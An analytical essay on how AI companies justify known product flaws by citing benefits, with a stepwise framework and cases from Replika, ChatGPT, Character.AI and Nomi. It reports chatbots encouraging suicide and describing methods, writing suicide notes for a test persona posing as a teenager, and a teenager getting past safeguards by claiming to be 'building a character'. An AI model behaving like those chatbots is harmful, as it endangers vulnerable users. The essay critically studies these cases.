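# How AI companies justify known flaws by pointing to a product's benefits, and how to judge the claim

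## What the argument says and the terms needed to judge it

AI companies sometimes learn that a product does harm but keep it in use because, they say, it does more good. For example, a chatbot that comforts lonely people may also draw some of them away from their friends, and a health app that reaches patients far from any clinic may give some of them wrong advice. Defending a flawed product by its benefits is an old practice and often a sound one. Doctors prescribe drugs with serious side effects, and countries allow driving even though cars kill people. But AI companies often make this defence without the evidence a drug maker would have to produce, so anyone judging it needs to know what evidence to ask for.

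The deployer is the company or public body that provides the product to users, whether or not it built the underlying model. A known flaw is a harmful behaviour or weakness that the deployer's own tests, staff, users or outside reports have documented while the product stays in use. A benefit claim is the statement that the product's good effects justify keeping it in use despite that flaw.

Three kinds of deployer make such claims. Makers of companion bots offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Makers of mission-driven apps present a product as serving a social purpose such as health care, education or access to public services. Frontier labs train and release the most capable AI models, and many other deployers build on them.

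### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The product serves a good purpose.
2. Serving that purpose brings people a benefit, B.
3. The known flaw brings people a harm, H.
4. B is greater than H.
5. Nobody can deliver B without H.
6. So the product should stay in use.

Companies usually state the first two. A purpose is easy to announce and hard to fault, and a benefit seems to follow from it, though a product can have an admirable purpose and achieve nothing. The harm tends to appear in softened form, if at all, and companies have a reason for that. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that a risk a firm has documented and left unaddressed can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged, because the document gives plaintiffs, regulators and competitors a guide to its weak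 points. (They are arguing for independent certification of AI products, which would ease exactly this problem, but the incentive they describe is real enough.)

Most companies leave the fourth premise for the audience to infer. Frontier labs come closest to stating it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments, and that Anthropic explicitly weighs risks and benefits when it defines its deployment standards. But a company can say that it weighs risks and benefits without showing how. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the labs' safety policies, criticises Google DeepMind for promising to balance "safety with innovation" without specifying a method.

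The conclusion depends heavily on the fifth premise, which usually goes unstated. Suppose a product does 100 units of good and 30 of harm on some common scale, a net gain of 70. An alternative design is a feasible version that keeps most of the benefit and has less of the flaw. If one would do 95 units of good and 5 of harm, a net gain of 90, the company should change the product, even though it can truthfully say that the current product's good outweighs its harm.

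A hidden assumption about B can be just as misleading. If the same people would have got 80 of their 100 units of good from something harmless that already existed, such as a telephone helpline, the product adds only 20 units of good against its 30 of harm, and the fourth premise is false. Real benefits and harms can seldom be measured on the same scale and often fall on different people, so the calculation will rarely be this simple, but the same two errors are still possible.

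### Three defences that are not benefit claims

Deployers facing criticism often add other defences to the benefit claim, and public debate tends to treat them all as one argument. A deployer may deny that the product caused the harm, blame the user for misusing it, or argue that its output is legally protected speech. Any of these defences may be right, but none of them addresses whether the product does enough good to justify a known flaw.

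OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, denied causation in November 2025 when it answered a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that his full chat history showed that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it. If a court accepts this, H shrinks and B does not change. But a company that asks what would have happened to a harmed user without the product has to ask the same about the users who credit it with helping them, since some of those would have recovered anyway.

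In the same filing, OpenAI attributed the boy's death to his "misuse" of the system, according to *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025). This defence concedes that something went wrong but shifts responsibility to the user. How much responsibility it can shift depends on what the company could foresee. Safety practice, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, requires an organisation to consider a system's foreseeable misuses as well as its intended use. By that standard, a pattern of misuse that a deployer found in its own tests is part of the known flaw. OpenAI made a similar argument in a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, telling the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

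The speech defence holds that the First Amendment to the US constitution, which protects free speech, bars courts from imposing liability for the harm, without disputing that the harm occurred. Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, used this defence when the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued over his suicide. *Free speech or culpable conduct*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that the company also argued that a ruling against it would violate its users' right to receive the chatbot's speech. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let the case go ahead. Courthouse News reported that she had found language models not to be speech, but in the order it quotes, she wrote only that the court was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site adds that she limited this to "this stage"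 of the case and allowed the company to assert its users' rights, so the question remains open.

*Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) argues that companies in such filings blame the machine or the user when output causes harm, but call the same output protected speech when someone tries to hold them to account for it. Its example is OpenAI's answer in the Raine case, in which the company pleaded the First Amendment, described ChatGPT as offered "as is" and said that the boy had got around its safeguards. This is an opinion piece, and lawyers routinely plead inconsistent defences, so the inconsistency proves less than the piece suggests. It is still a good reason to judge each defence separately and not to let a strong one make a weak benefit claim seem stronger.

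### Why companies seldom simply repair the flaw

When a company defends a flaw in ordinary software by pointing to the product's benefits, the natural reply is that it should fix the bug. Most of the AI products discussed here run on language models, which do not have bugs in that sense. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to calculate how probable each possible next word is, and it writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a good answer one time and a dangerous one the next. There is no faulty line of code for an engineer to delete, so the flaw has to be described by how often the model gives bad answers.

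How bad a given failure rate is depends on the use. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that produces offensive content 1% of the time. That rate may be acceptable in a general assistant, but it might be enough to rule out using the chatbot in a mental-health service. Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times, a test of 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. At the same rate, a product that sends a million replies a day will produce about a hundred harmful ones.

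Developers can lower the rate by training the model further on examples of better behaviour, giving it stricter instructions, or putting a filter between it and the user. But further training adjusts the same internal settings that produce all the model's other answers, so a model trained to respond cautiously to talk about suicide may also refuse an ordinary question from a nurse or a grieving parent. A strict filter has the same drawback. These side effects make the fifth premise somewhat plausible, and companies are entitled to point them out, but they do not establish it. Even if a flaw is hard to eliminate, the company might be able to halve its rate with little harm to anyone, and only a test of an alternative design can show whether it could.

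### The terms of comparison and measurement

The comparison case is what would have happened to the same people without the product, or with the best available alternative. Nobody can observe it directly, because the same person cannot both use the product and not use it. A randomised trial estimates it by assigning people by chance to the product or to a comparison group. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences to the product.

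In an invented example, a company gives its companion bot to 500 lonely adults, and their loneliness scores fall by 10 points in two months. People often sign up when they feel at their worst, so many would have felt better by then without the bot. If a second group of 500, randomly assigned to wait for the bot, improves by 8 points in that time, the bot accounts for only 2 of the 10 points.

Even the 2 is an estimate, since another thousand people would have given a slightly different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value about 95 times in 100 if they repeated the study many times. If the interval here ran from −0.5 to 4.5, the result would be compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit, or a slight worsening, so a company could not honestly report either that the bot reduces loneliness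 or that it fails to.

The same caution applies to reassuring claims about harm. If a company runs 1,000 test conversations and sees no harmful reply, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. Whether a test finds any cases depends on its size as well as on the product.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the deployer has taken reasonable protective measures. Older safety-critical industries compare it with a fixed limit. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Marginal risk is the risk a product adds to what would exist anyway, for instance because competitors offer the same thing. It is a legitimate idea, since withdrawing a product does little good if its users can get an identical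 one elsewhere. But the size of the marginal risk depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found AI developers using several: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models.

A moving baseline can hide a large increase in risk. If each new model is 5% riskier than the one before, every release looks like a small step, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher than at the start.

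### Many lists of harms, no agreed list of benefits

Published lists of risks can help someone fill in H. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of the same name that holds 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications. An earlier version, which Truong and colleagues cited in 2025, had 777 risks from 43 classifications. One scheme surveyed in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) divides 10 main risks into 21 groups and then into 70 subcategories for testing. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, complain that no agreed list of harms exists and that writers rarely define "harm" precisely. Still, a judge can use these lists to check whether a deployer has overlooked a kind of harm.

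There is much less for B. Truong and colleagues found no consensus on how to classify AI's benefits, only four recurring themes: productivity, access to information, personalised help, and faster research. One attempt at a fuller scheme, in *Responsible AI* (2026), takes a business's point of view. Its largest items include automation, lower costs and fewer errors, which don't help us judge whether a companion bot leaves a teenager better or worse off.

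The rules have the same gap. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten governance instruments, including the high-risk provisions of the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A product could therefore satisfy the leading instruments without measurably benefiting anyone.

People often discuss AI's benefits but rarely measure them, so a benefit claim can pass for common knowledge when nobody has checked it. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy documents from US states, found that they covered benefits in far more depth than risks and mentioned no risks at all for agriculture. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for deciding which AI projects to fund, sensibly treats reported benefits as "hypotheses with no evidence level". When applied to an inventory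 of US government projects, the framework put a tool for summarising incidents on hold even though its claimed benefits included numbers.

### The order of the steps

The order in which a judge takes up these questions affects the answer. Standard risk management, in the outline that Ziosi and colleagues follow, sets the criteria for an acceptable risk before anyone analyses the risk itself, which makes it harder to choose a standard that the product happens to meet. A benefit claim calls for the same discipline:

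1. Write the claim down. Name the product, the users, the benefit and the flaw, and say in advance what finding would defeat the claim.
2. Size the harm: how often the flaw shows itself, how badly it hurts people, and what the deployer knew.
3. Test the benefit. Check first that the evidence concerns this product and these users, because an excellent study of something else settles nothing.
4. Choose the comparison. A tutoring app may beat no tutoring and lose to a cheap textbook.
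5. Look for a safer design, and ask how much of the benefit it would cost.
6. Weigh what is left, which means the residual risk against the benefit that the product adds over the comparison case.

Companies tend to start at the sixth step, presenting the benefits and harms as already weighed. Even a judge who has worked through the first five steps may not reach a clear answer at the sixth. Cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to quantify, as Ziosi and colleagues warn, and its use for the most capable AI systems remains largely untested. When the analysis can't settle the question, the judge has to rely on the limits written down at the start.

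## The forms the argument takes

Companies rarely set out all five premises. They usually make the argument in a sentence or two in an interview, a social media post or a legal filing, and most of these statements take one of seven forms. Each form depends on particular premises, so anyone judging the claim can use its form to work out what evidence to ask for.

Five of the seven forms appear in one interview with Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Replika, a companion bot that the company says has more than 30 million users. She founded it after her best friend died in a car accident and she began coding a chatbot to replace him. Rödder interviewed her in San Francisco in October 2025 for *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, and MindSite News published the conversation the following February. Kuyda had stepped down as chief executive earlier in 2025 but still advised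 the company. She was answering off the cuff in a café, so it is only fair to look for the best argument behind each answer.

### It saves lives

Rödder raised the worry that people who rely on companion bots become isolated. Kuyda agreed that there was "a big risk", as with any technology, but cited research that she said showed Replika "can reduce feelings of loneliness and suicidal thoughts". The suicide finding comes from a survey of users, who self-reported the effect. This form of the argument relies on the second and fourth premises, that the benefit exists and that it is larger than the harm.

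This argument is stronger than critics tend to allow, because prevented deaths go unreported. Suppose a bot with 30 million users prevents one suicide for every 100,000 of them and contributes to one for every million. It prevents 300 deaths and contributes to 30, and newspapers report only the 30. The company would have good reason to keep the bot running while working on the flaw. But if the bot prevented 30 deaths and contributed to 300, the company would still have grateful users to quote, so testimonials can't show whether the bot prevents more deaths than it contributes to.

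A randomised trial could in principle show that a product prevents suicides, but suicide is too rare for a trial of ordinary size. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, a one-year trial would need more than 300,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving. Researchers therefore measure suicidal thoughts or attempts, which are more common. A company with evidence about suicidal thoughts should claim that its product reduces those thoughts, not that it saves lives.

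The company also needs a count of the conversations in which the bot made things worse. When Rödder asked how Kuyda could rule out a death like Adam Raine's, she said, "We can't guarantee that," and added that nothing like it had happened at Replika so far. Her answer was honest, but a company may never hear of such a death unless a family finds the chats and complains.

### The problem existed before us

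"We're not in an epidemic of loneliness because of companion apps," Kuyda said; "we were already there before". She is right about the order of events, and her point weakens one common kind of evidence. If a survey finds that users of companion bots are lonelier than other people, that may be because lonely people download the bots. OpenAI made the same argument about one person when it told the court that Raine's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. Both Kuyda and OpenAI are disputing the third premise, that the flaw causes the harm.

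However, we can't tell from a problem's history whether a product makes it better or worse. A clinic can treat patients badly even though it didn't cause their illnesses. And if a company markets a bot to lonely people, it should have planned for their loneliness. The company can cite that loneliness to argue that it caused less of the harm, but the loneliness also made the harm easier to foresee.

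To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow equally lonely people with and without the bot, for months and preferably longer. If the users' loneliness rose while the others' stayed level, the defence would fail, however lonely the users had been at the start. If both groups followed the same path, the company could fairly say that it had inherited the problem. (It would also have to stop claiming to relieve it.)

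### Every tool can harm

Kuyda compared Replika to a knife, which one person may use to murder someone and another to make a friend a salad. Rödder objected that we learn to handle knives as children, but nobody teaches us to handle AI companions. Kuyda then compared Replika to a smartphone instead, which she said was probably bad for us in many ways but also good for us.

The knife illustrates the fifth premise, since a blade too dull to cut a finger won't cut a tomato either. The most persuasive version of this point about AI comes from a psychiatrist with no product to defend. In The Star's *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025), the director of the digital psychiatry clinic at a Harvard teaching hospital says that nobody can guarantee that an AI system will be completely safe, and that the remedy is to educate people about what these tools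 are. If he is right, anyone who demands perfect safety is in effect asking for a ban and should acknowledge that.

But a knife maker loses control of the knife once it is sold, whereas a deployer runs every conversation on computers it controls and can change the product for all its users overnight. The same article points out that the conversational design of these systems can quickly confuse people about the systems' limits, a problem knives don't have. Kuyda herself didn't use the comparison to shift responsibility to users. When Rödder suggested that she was putting a lot of responsibility on them, she replied that it lay with the founders of companion apps.

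The relevant evidence is what share of harmful replies appear in ordinary use on default settings, and what share appear only when users deliberately try to get them. If nearly all of them take deliberate effort, the product is something like a knife, in that the harm depends mostly on how people choose to use it.

### The technology is coming anyway

Pressed again on isolation, Kuyda said she was not calling it good, but "This technology is coming, and it can be wonderful." She added that criticism alone doesn't build anything. The claim is that the marginal risk is close to zero, because users would meet the same harm without this company. It has some merit. Rödder mentions more than 300 active companion apps, so if Replika closed, many of its users could move to a rival with weaker safeguards, and a founder who believes her own safety team is strong has a reason to stay in business. Frontier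 labs say much the same about their competitors.

Even if companion bots are inevitable as a technology, the flaws in a particular product may not be. Australia is a small test case, where the technology still arrived but in a different form. In October 2025 its online safety regulator, eSafety, required four companion services to explain how they protected children. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* records how the services changed around that time. Chub AI had already blocked all Australian users on 1 October, about two weeks before the formal notices went out. Chai later stopped offering Australians free access, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for those under 18.

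This evidence is weaker than it looks, because eSafety's findings cover what the companies did but not where their users went. Before it withdrew, Chub AI answered some Australian searches with a notice that local law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN" (a tool that disguises a user's location). Anyone judging the defence would want to know how many people moved elsewhere after a service closed or tightened its rules, and whether they ended up somewhere worse. The defence is good if most users ended up somewhere worse, but if most stopped, or stayed and used the safer version, the company was adding risk.

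### A fix would spoil the product for the many

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI and whose company xAI competes with it, warned people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. He shared posts linking it to a murder-suicide and, according to TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* (2026), to nine deaths in all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 20 January in a post that Complex's *ChatGPT Murder-Suicide* quotes at length. He wrote that almost a billion people used ChatGPT and "some of them may be in very fragile mental states". OpenAI had to protect them while "making sure our guardrails still allow all of our users to benefit". Guardrails are the rules and filters that keep a model from producing harmful output. Altman also complained, with some justice, that Musk attacked ChatGPT for being too restrictive one day and too relaxed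 the next.

Altman said that protecting some users has drawbacks for others, which is the fifth premise in its most defensible form. He did not say that the benefits justified some deaths. Simple arithmetic supports his claim. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a person in real danger, and that a filter catches 90% of those conversations while wrongly interrupting 2% of the rest. In a million conversations, it correctly catches 900 and wrongly interrupts about 20,000, or 22 for every correct catch. Because dangerous conversations are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly interrupt people who are not in danger.

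How much that matters depends on what the filter does to the 20,000. If ChatGPT refuses to continue, a nurse doesn't get an answer and a novelist doesn't get a scene, but they lose almost nothing if it adds a helpline number and carries on. "Guardrails" can mean either response, so the trade-off Altman described may be severe for one kind of protection and trivial for another.

OpenAI is well placed to test this because it has been changing its guardrails. After the Raines sued, it announced changes including parental controls and alerts to parents whose teenager might be in distress (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI also says in an undated statement, *Our commitment to community safety*, that it has improved how ChatGPT recognises subtle warning signs across long conversations. The company could publish the rates of harmful replies and needless refusals before and after each change. If harmful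 replies fell sharply and refusals barely changed, that would show the earlier version didn't need the flaw, whereas a sharp rise in refusals would support Altman's claim.

### Restriction would betray a value

In late January 2025, a companion bot called Erin told Al Nowatzki, a podcaster in Minnesota, to kill himself and described ways of doing it. He had been talking to Erin for five months on Nomi, a platform made by a small company named Glimpse AI. Nowatzki was in no danger. He tests chatbots by steering them into absurd situations, and he had told Erin that another woman had shot it dead and that it was now speaking from the afterlife. He reported the exchange to the company and asked for a hard stop whenever suicide came up, or at least a helpline number. A support specialist answered that "we don't want to put any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts", though the company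 also cared about "the seriousness of suicide awareness". Guo (2025) first reported the exchange in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*, published in MIT Technology Review on 6 February.

Taken literally, the reply means that a guardrail wrongs the bot. Nowatzki wrote back that the bots were not beings with thoughts and feelings, and got no further reply. Whether an AI system could have interests is a serious philosophical question, but a company that wants to rely on an answer has to argue for it. Glimpse AI is poorly placed to do so because it lets customers choose their bot's personality and sex drive, which is hard to reconcile with respect for the bot's freedom of expression.

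The argument is much stronger when the freedom belongs to the user. An adult in despair may want to speak frankly, and a bot that changes the subject could leave that person more alone than before. An unnamed representative of Glimpse AI came close to making this argument in an email to Guo, writing that "simple word blocks" and a refusal to discuss anything sensitive "have severe consequences of their own". Altman appealed to a related value, respect for adult users, when he announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). Societies let adults take risks that would fail a cost-benefit test, such as mountaineering, so a claim of this kind can succeed even where the fourth premise fails.

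Data can't prove a value wrong, but a judge can check whether the restriction would violate it. Users can be free to talk about suicide without a bot that recommends it. A company also can't rely on respect for adult choice until it knows that its users are adults, and eSafety found that none of the four services it questioned had robust age checks between July and September 2025. Replika asks new users to state their age but not to prove it. When Rödder raised this with Kuyda, she asked what the alternative would be and said that people don't want to show an ID.

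A company's own conduct is evidence too. Users had been reporting on the company's Discord channel, a public chat forum, since at least 2023 that Nomi bots brought up suicide, so the flaw was known well before Nowatzki wrote in. The representative told Guo that "malicious users" might try to get round the bot's good instincts. Nowatzki then tried a new bot on default settings, and within six prompts it was recommending suicide methods. The next day he found two unprompted messages from the bot urging him to go through with it. Two tests by one determined man can't show how often this happens, but they show that it took no elaborate set-up, and they somewhat weaken the comparison with knives.

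Glimpse AI later told eSafety that it had added a hidden, permanent instruction to every Nomi to reject the encouragement of self-harm, the kind of restriction its support specialist had called censorship. It added the instruction after September 2025, at least eight months after Nowatzki's report. During the months that eSafety examined, Nomi still did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. The AI Incident Database records the case as *Incident 1041* and links it to another from September 2025, in which a Nomi bot allegedly told an Australian user to stab his father.

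### Future benefits will dwarf present harms

On 25 November 2025, OpenAI answered the Raine lawsuit and published a statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). In it, OpenAI offered the family its sympathy and promised to keep "improving our technology in line with our mission", whatever happened in court. In a different lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) described that mission as "ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.

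In its court filing, OpenAI made a more conventional defense. It denied that ChatGPT caused the death, alleged misuse, and cited its terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. According to NBC News, in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company also blamed the boy's "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to his distress. It said that GPT-4o, the version he used, had passed thorough mental-health testing.

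Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing and was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The family says the boy got past the warnings with harmless-sounding excuses, such as that he was "building a character". A safeguard so easy to bypass would itself be part of the flaw.

OpenAI mentions its mission almost everywhere, so it would be unfair to read the mention in this statement as an argument that future good excuses a death. The definition quoted above also opens the company's reply to a trade-secret suit from xAI, and OpenAI (2025) invoked the mission in counterclaims against Musk to defend its corporate restructuring. Still, readers who see the mission next to a denial of blame can easily conclude for themselves that a company pursuing so great a good deserves some patience. Eight state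 attorneys general have drawn the opposite conclusion. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises their lawsuits, filed in October 2026, in which they accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety and list its largely abandoned non-profit status among the things that made it look safe. The courts have yet to test these allegations.

Kuyda made the forward-looking argument more directly when she said of companion bots and loneliness, "I think we can use them to get out of it again." The strongest version of the argument relies on expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. If advanced AI had even a 1% chance of preventing ten million deaths from disease, the expected gain would be 100,000 lives, and the harm from any one chatbot flaw would look small by comparison.

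Even if a company's estimate of future benefits is right, it can weigh against the harm only the part of those benefits that depends on leaving the flaw in place. If the flaw is a weak suicide safeguard and the promised benefit is a cure for a disease, the question is whether a better safeguard would delay the cure, and by how long. Income from a chatbot may well pay for medical research, but the relevant figure is then the difference between the income with the safeguard and without it, which might be very little. To support its claim, a company would have to produce a dated forecast with a measurable result, its record on earlier forecasts, and an estimate of what the repair would cost. A promise with no date should carry little weight because it can never be proved wrong.

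### Why insiders may sincerely believe weak claims

People who make these arguments may not know better. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999) offers an explanation of how decent people come to do harm. In his account, most people keep to their moral standards because they would think less of themselves otherwise. But this self-censure has to be activated, and people have many ways of switching it off without giving up their standards, a process he calls moral disengagement. They can redescribe what they are doing, obscure their own part in it, play down the consequences, or blame the victim.

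People can redescribe harmful conduct through moral justification, presenting it to themselves and others as serving a worthy purpose. Bandura thought this especially powerful because it lets people take pride in the work as well as removing their guilt. Someone who has spent years building a bot to relieve loneliness, perhaps after a loss of her own, has strong reasons to see it as a good deed, and so will find reports of harm hard to believe.

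Another form is advantageous comparison, which makes conduct look better by setting it beside something worse. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, gives the example "My product kills people, but not as many as cigarettes do." When Kuyda was asked about age checks in her interview, she said that Instagram was clearly harmful to children and didn't ask for an ID either. Asked about regulation, she said that one would have to ban porn and video games first. Altman, in his reply to Musk, wrote that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by Musk's company, Tesla. That may be a fair reply to Musk, but it has no bearing on whether ChatGPT is safe enough.

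Bandura broke this kind of reasoning into two judgements: that the harmless options would not work, and that the harmful act will prevent more suffering than it causes. He was writing about political violence, but these are almost exactly the fifth and fourth premises of a benefit claim, respectively. He warned that such calculations are "quite slippery in specific applications", because they depend on predictions and because people who already prefer one option tend to judge the situation in a way that favours it. A company that has already built and sold its product is in a similar position.

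It is uncertain how far the theory applies to AI companies. Most of Bandura's examples come from war, executions and terrorism. He also discussed business, including the tobacco industry's long denial that nicotine is addictive and a gun-trade executive who said, "We design weapons, not for the bad guys, but for the good guys." But he conceded that much work remained on how the process operates across whole industries.

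A deeper difficulty is that someone who turns off a moral principle can look identical, from the outside, to someone who keeps it fully in view and decides that another one matters more. Bandura's theory explains breaches of principle in the first way. *Moral disengagement as psychological construct* (Dahl and Waltzer, 2018) gives the example of Edward Snowden, who broke a promise of secrecy when he leaked American intelligence secrets. Some people call him a hero and others call him disloyal. An oncologist who gives a patient a poisonous drug also cites a worthy purpose and compares the drug with something worse, the cancer, and is usually right on both counts.

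A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive to believe it. Kuyda has an interest in Replika's reputation, but Replika may still reduce loneliness. Critics have motives too, since Musk owns a competitor and Edelson represents a client. Rejecting a benefit claim because the speaker profits from it is as much a mistake about evidence as accepting it because the speaker is sincere.

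The theory can suggest where to look. Bandura observed that people in authority often leave obvious questions unasked so that they never learn what they would rather not know. Glimpse AI told eSafety that it no longer recorded error rates for some of its safety tools and did not know the rates for others. The company had seven employees, none assigned full-time to safety, and may simply have been too busy. Whatever the reason, it could not have said how often those tools failed, and without that information nobody could weigh Nomi's benefits against its harms.

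## Establishing the flaw, its size and what the company knew

Glimpse AI did not know how often its safety tools failed. OpenAI has measured far more about ChatGPT and published some of the results, but even its figures don't include the numbers most needed to judge whether the product's benefits justify its flaws.

The size of a harm depends on how many people encounter situations where the flaw matters, how often the product then fails them, and how much worse off a failure leaves them. The evidence comes from the company's usage data, outside tests, incident reports and court records. All of these can mislead, because companies decide what to count, testers pick hard cases, people report only the incidents they notice, and lawyers write complaints to win their cases.

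### Counting people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The news site The Decoder calculated that this was about 1.2 million people a week, based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

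That is a count of people in distress, not of people ChatGPT harmed or even gave a bad answer to. In US government surveys, more than 1% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year, so any service with 800 million users will have many such people among them. The proportion would be far higher among callers to a crisis line, and nobody would blame the line for that.

To estimate how much harm ChatGPT does to these people in distress, we would need to know how often it replies badly to them and how those replies affect them. OpenAI published neither figure. It did estimate that recent changes had cut the rate of replies falling short of its guidelines by 65%, but without the original rate we can't tell how many poor replies remain. If each of the 1.2 million people gets one reply that matters, a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 3.5% would still leave 42,000 people a week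 with a poor reply, while a fall from 1% to 0.35% would leave 4,200.

OpenAI also reported a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which automated graders found 91% of the new model's replies acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose conversations likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would therefore not give a valid estimate of weekly failures.

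The improvement should also be treated with some caution. OpenAI uses the same written guides to train the model and to grade it, and a model trained on the guides will tend to score well when graded by them. Clinicians are a better check, although OpenAI recruited them. They found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from the newer model than from GPT-4o, an older one. But they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, so even their judgments are rather noisy.

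OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system produces some false alarms, which could inflate the 0.15% estimate. If 0.05% of users were planning suicide, a detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of everyone else would flag about 0.14% of all users, nearly three times the true share. OpenAI may well correct for this, but it doesn't give the detector's error rates in its post, and it warns that the estimates could change materially. Detectors also miss cases. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because the software rated the content as less serious than it was.

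A rate per message can also make a problem look smaller than a rate per user. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of messages, which sounds much lower than 0.15% of users, even though the message figure also included implicit signs. Similarly, if a safeguard works on 99.9% of messages and its failures are independent, someone who sends 1,000 messages on the subject has a 63% chance of at least one failure. The real risk may be higher, since OpenAI has said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A deployer that quotes a rate per message should also give the rate per user, with the heaviest users shown separately.

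### What a clean test can rule out

Outside testers don't depend on the company's definitions, and they need only one bad reply to show that a flaw exists. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) cited a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. It also wrote three suicide notes for an invented 13-year-old girl. This is good evidence of a flaw, but it doesn't show how often real teenagers meet it, because the researchers chose their prompts to find failures.

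A test that finds nothing can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose the true failure rate is p and a tester runs n independent conversations. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 clean conversations, it gives the earlier ceiling of 3 in 1,000. At that rate, there would be 3,600 failures a week among 1.2 million distressed users. Lowering the ceiling to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean conversations, which is feasible if software runs the test. A single failure in n conversations raises the ceiling to about 5/n.

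The rule works only if the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. A thousand variations on one script count as far fewer than a thousand tests, and short chats can't reveal a flaw that appears only after several hours. So a company that reports finding no flaw should also say how it chose the conversations and how long they lasted.

### Why a list of deaths is hard to interpret

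Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy group, lists eleven suicides "attributed to AI companions and companion-like products" in *Counterfeit Companionship*, relying partly on lawsuits brought by families. The list includes Sewell Setzer III, the 14-year-old whose mother sued Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, so the list is not limited to apps marketed as companions.

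The true number of deaths these products caused could be much higher, because a death usually gets on such a list only if somebody finds the conversations, connects them with the death and goes public. The list is also dated. By October 2026, OpenAI alone faced dozens of private suits over various harms, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

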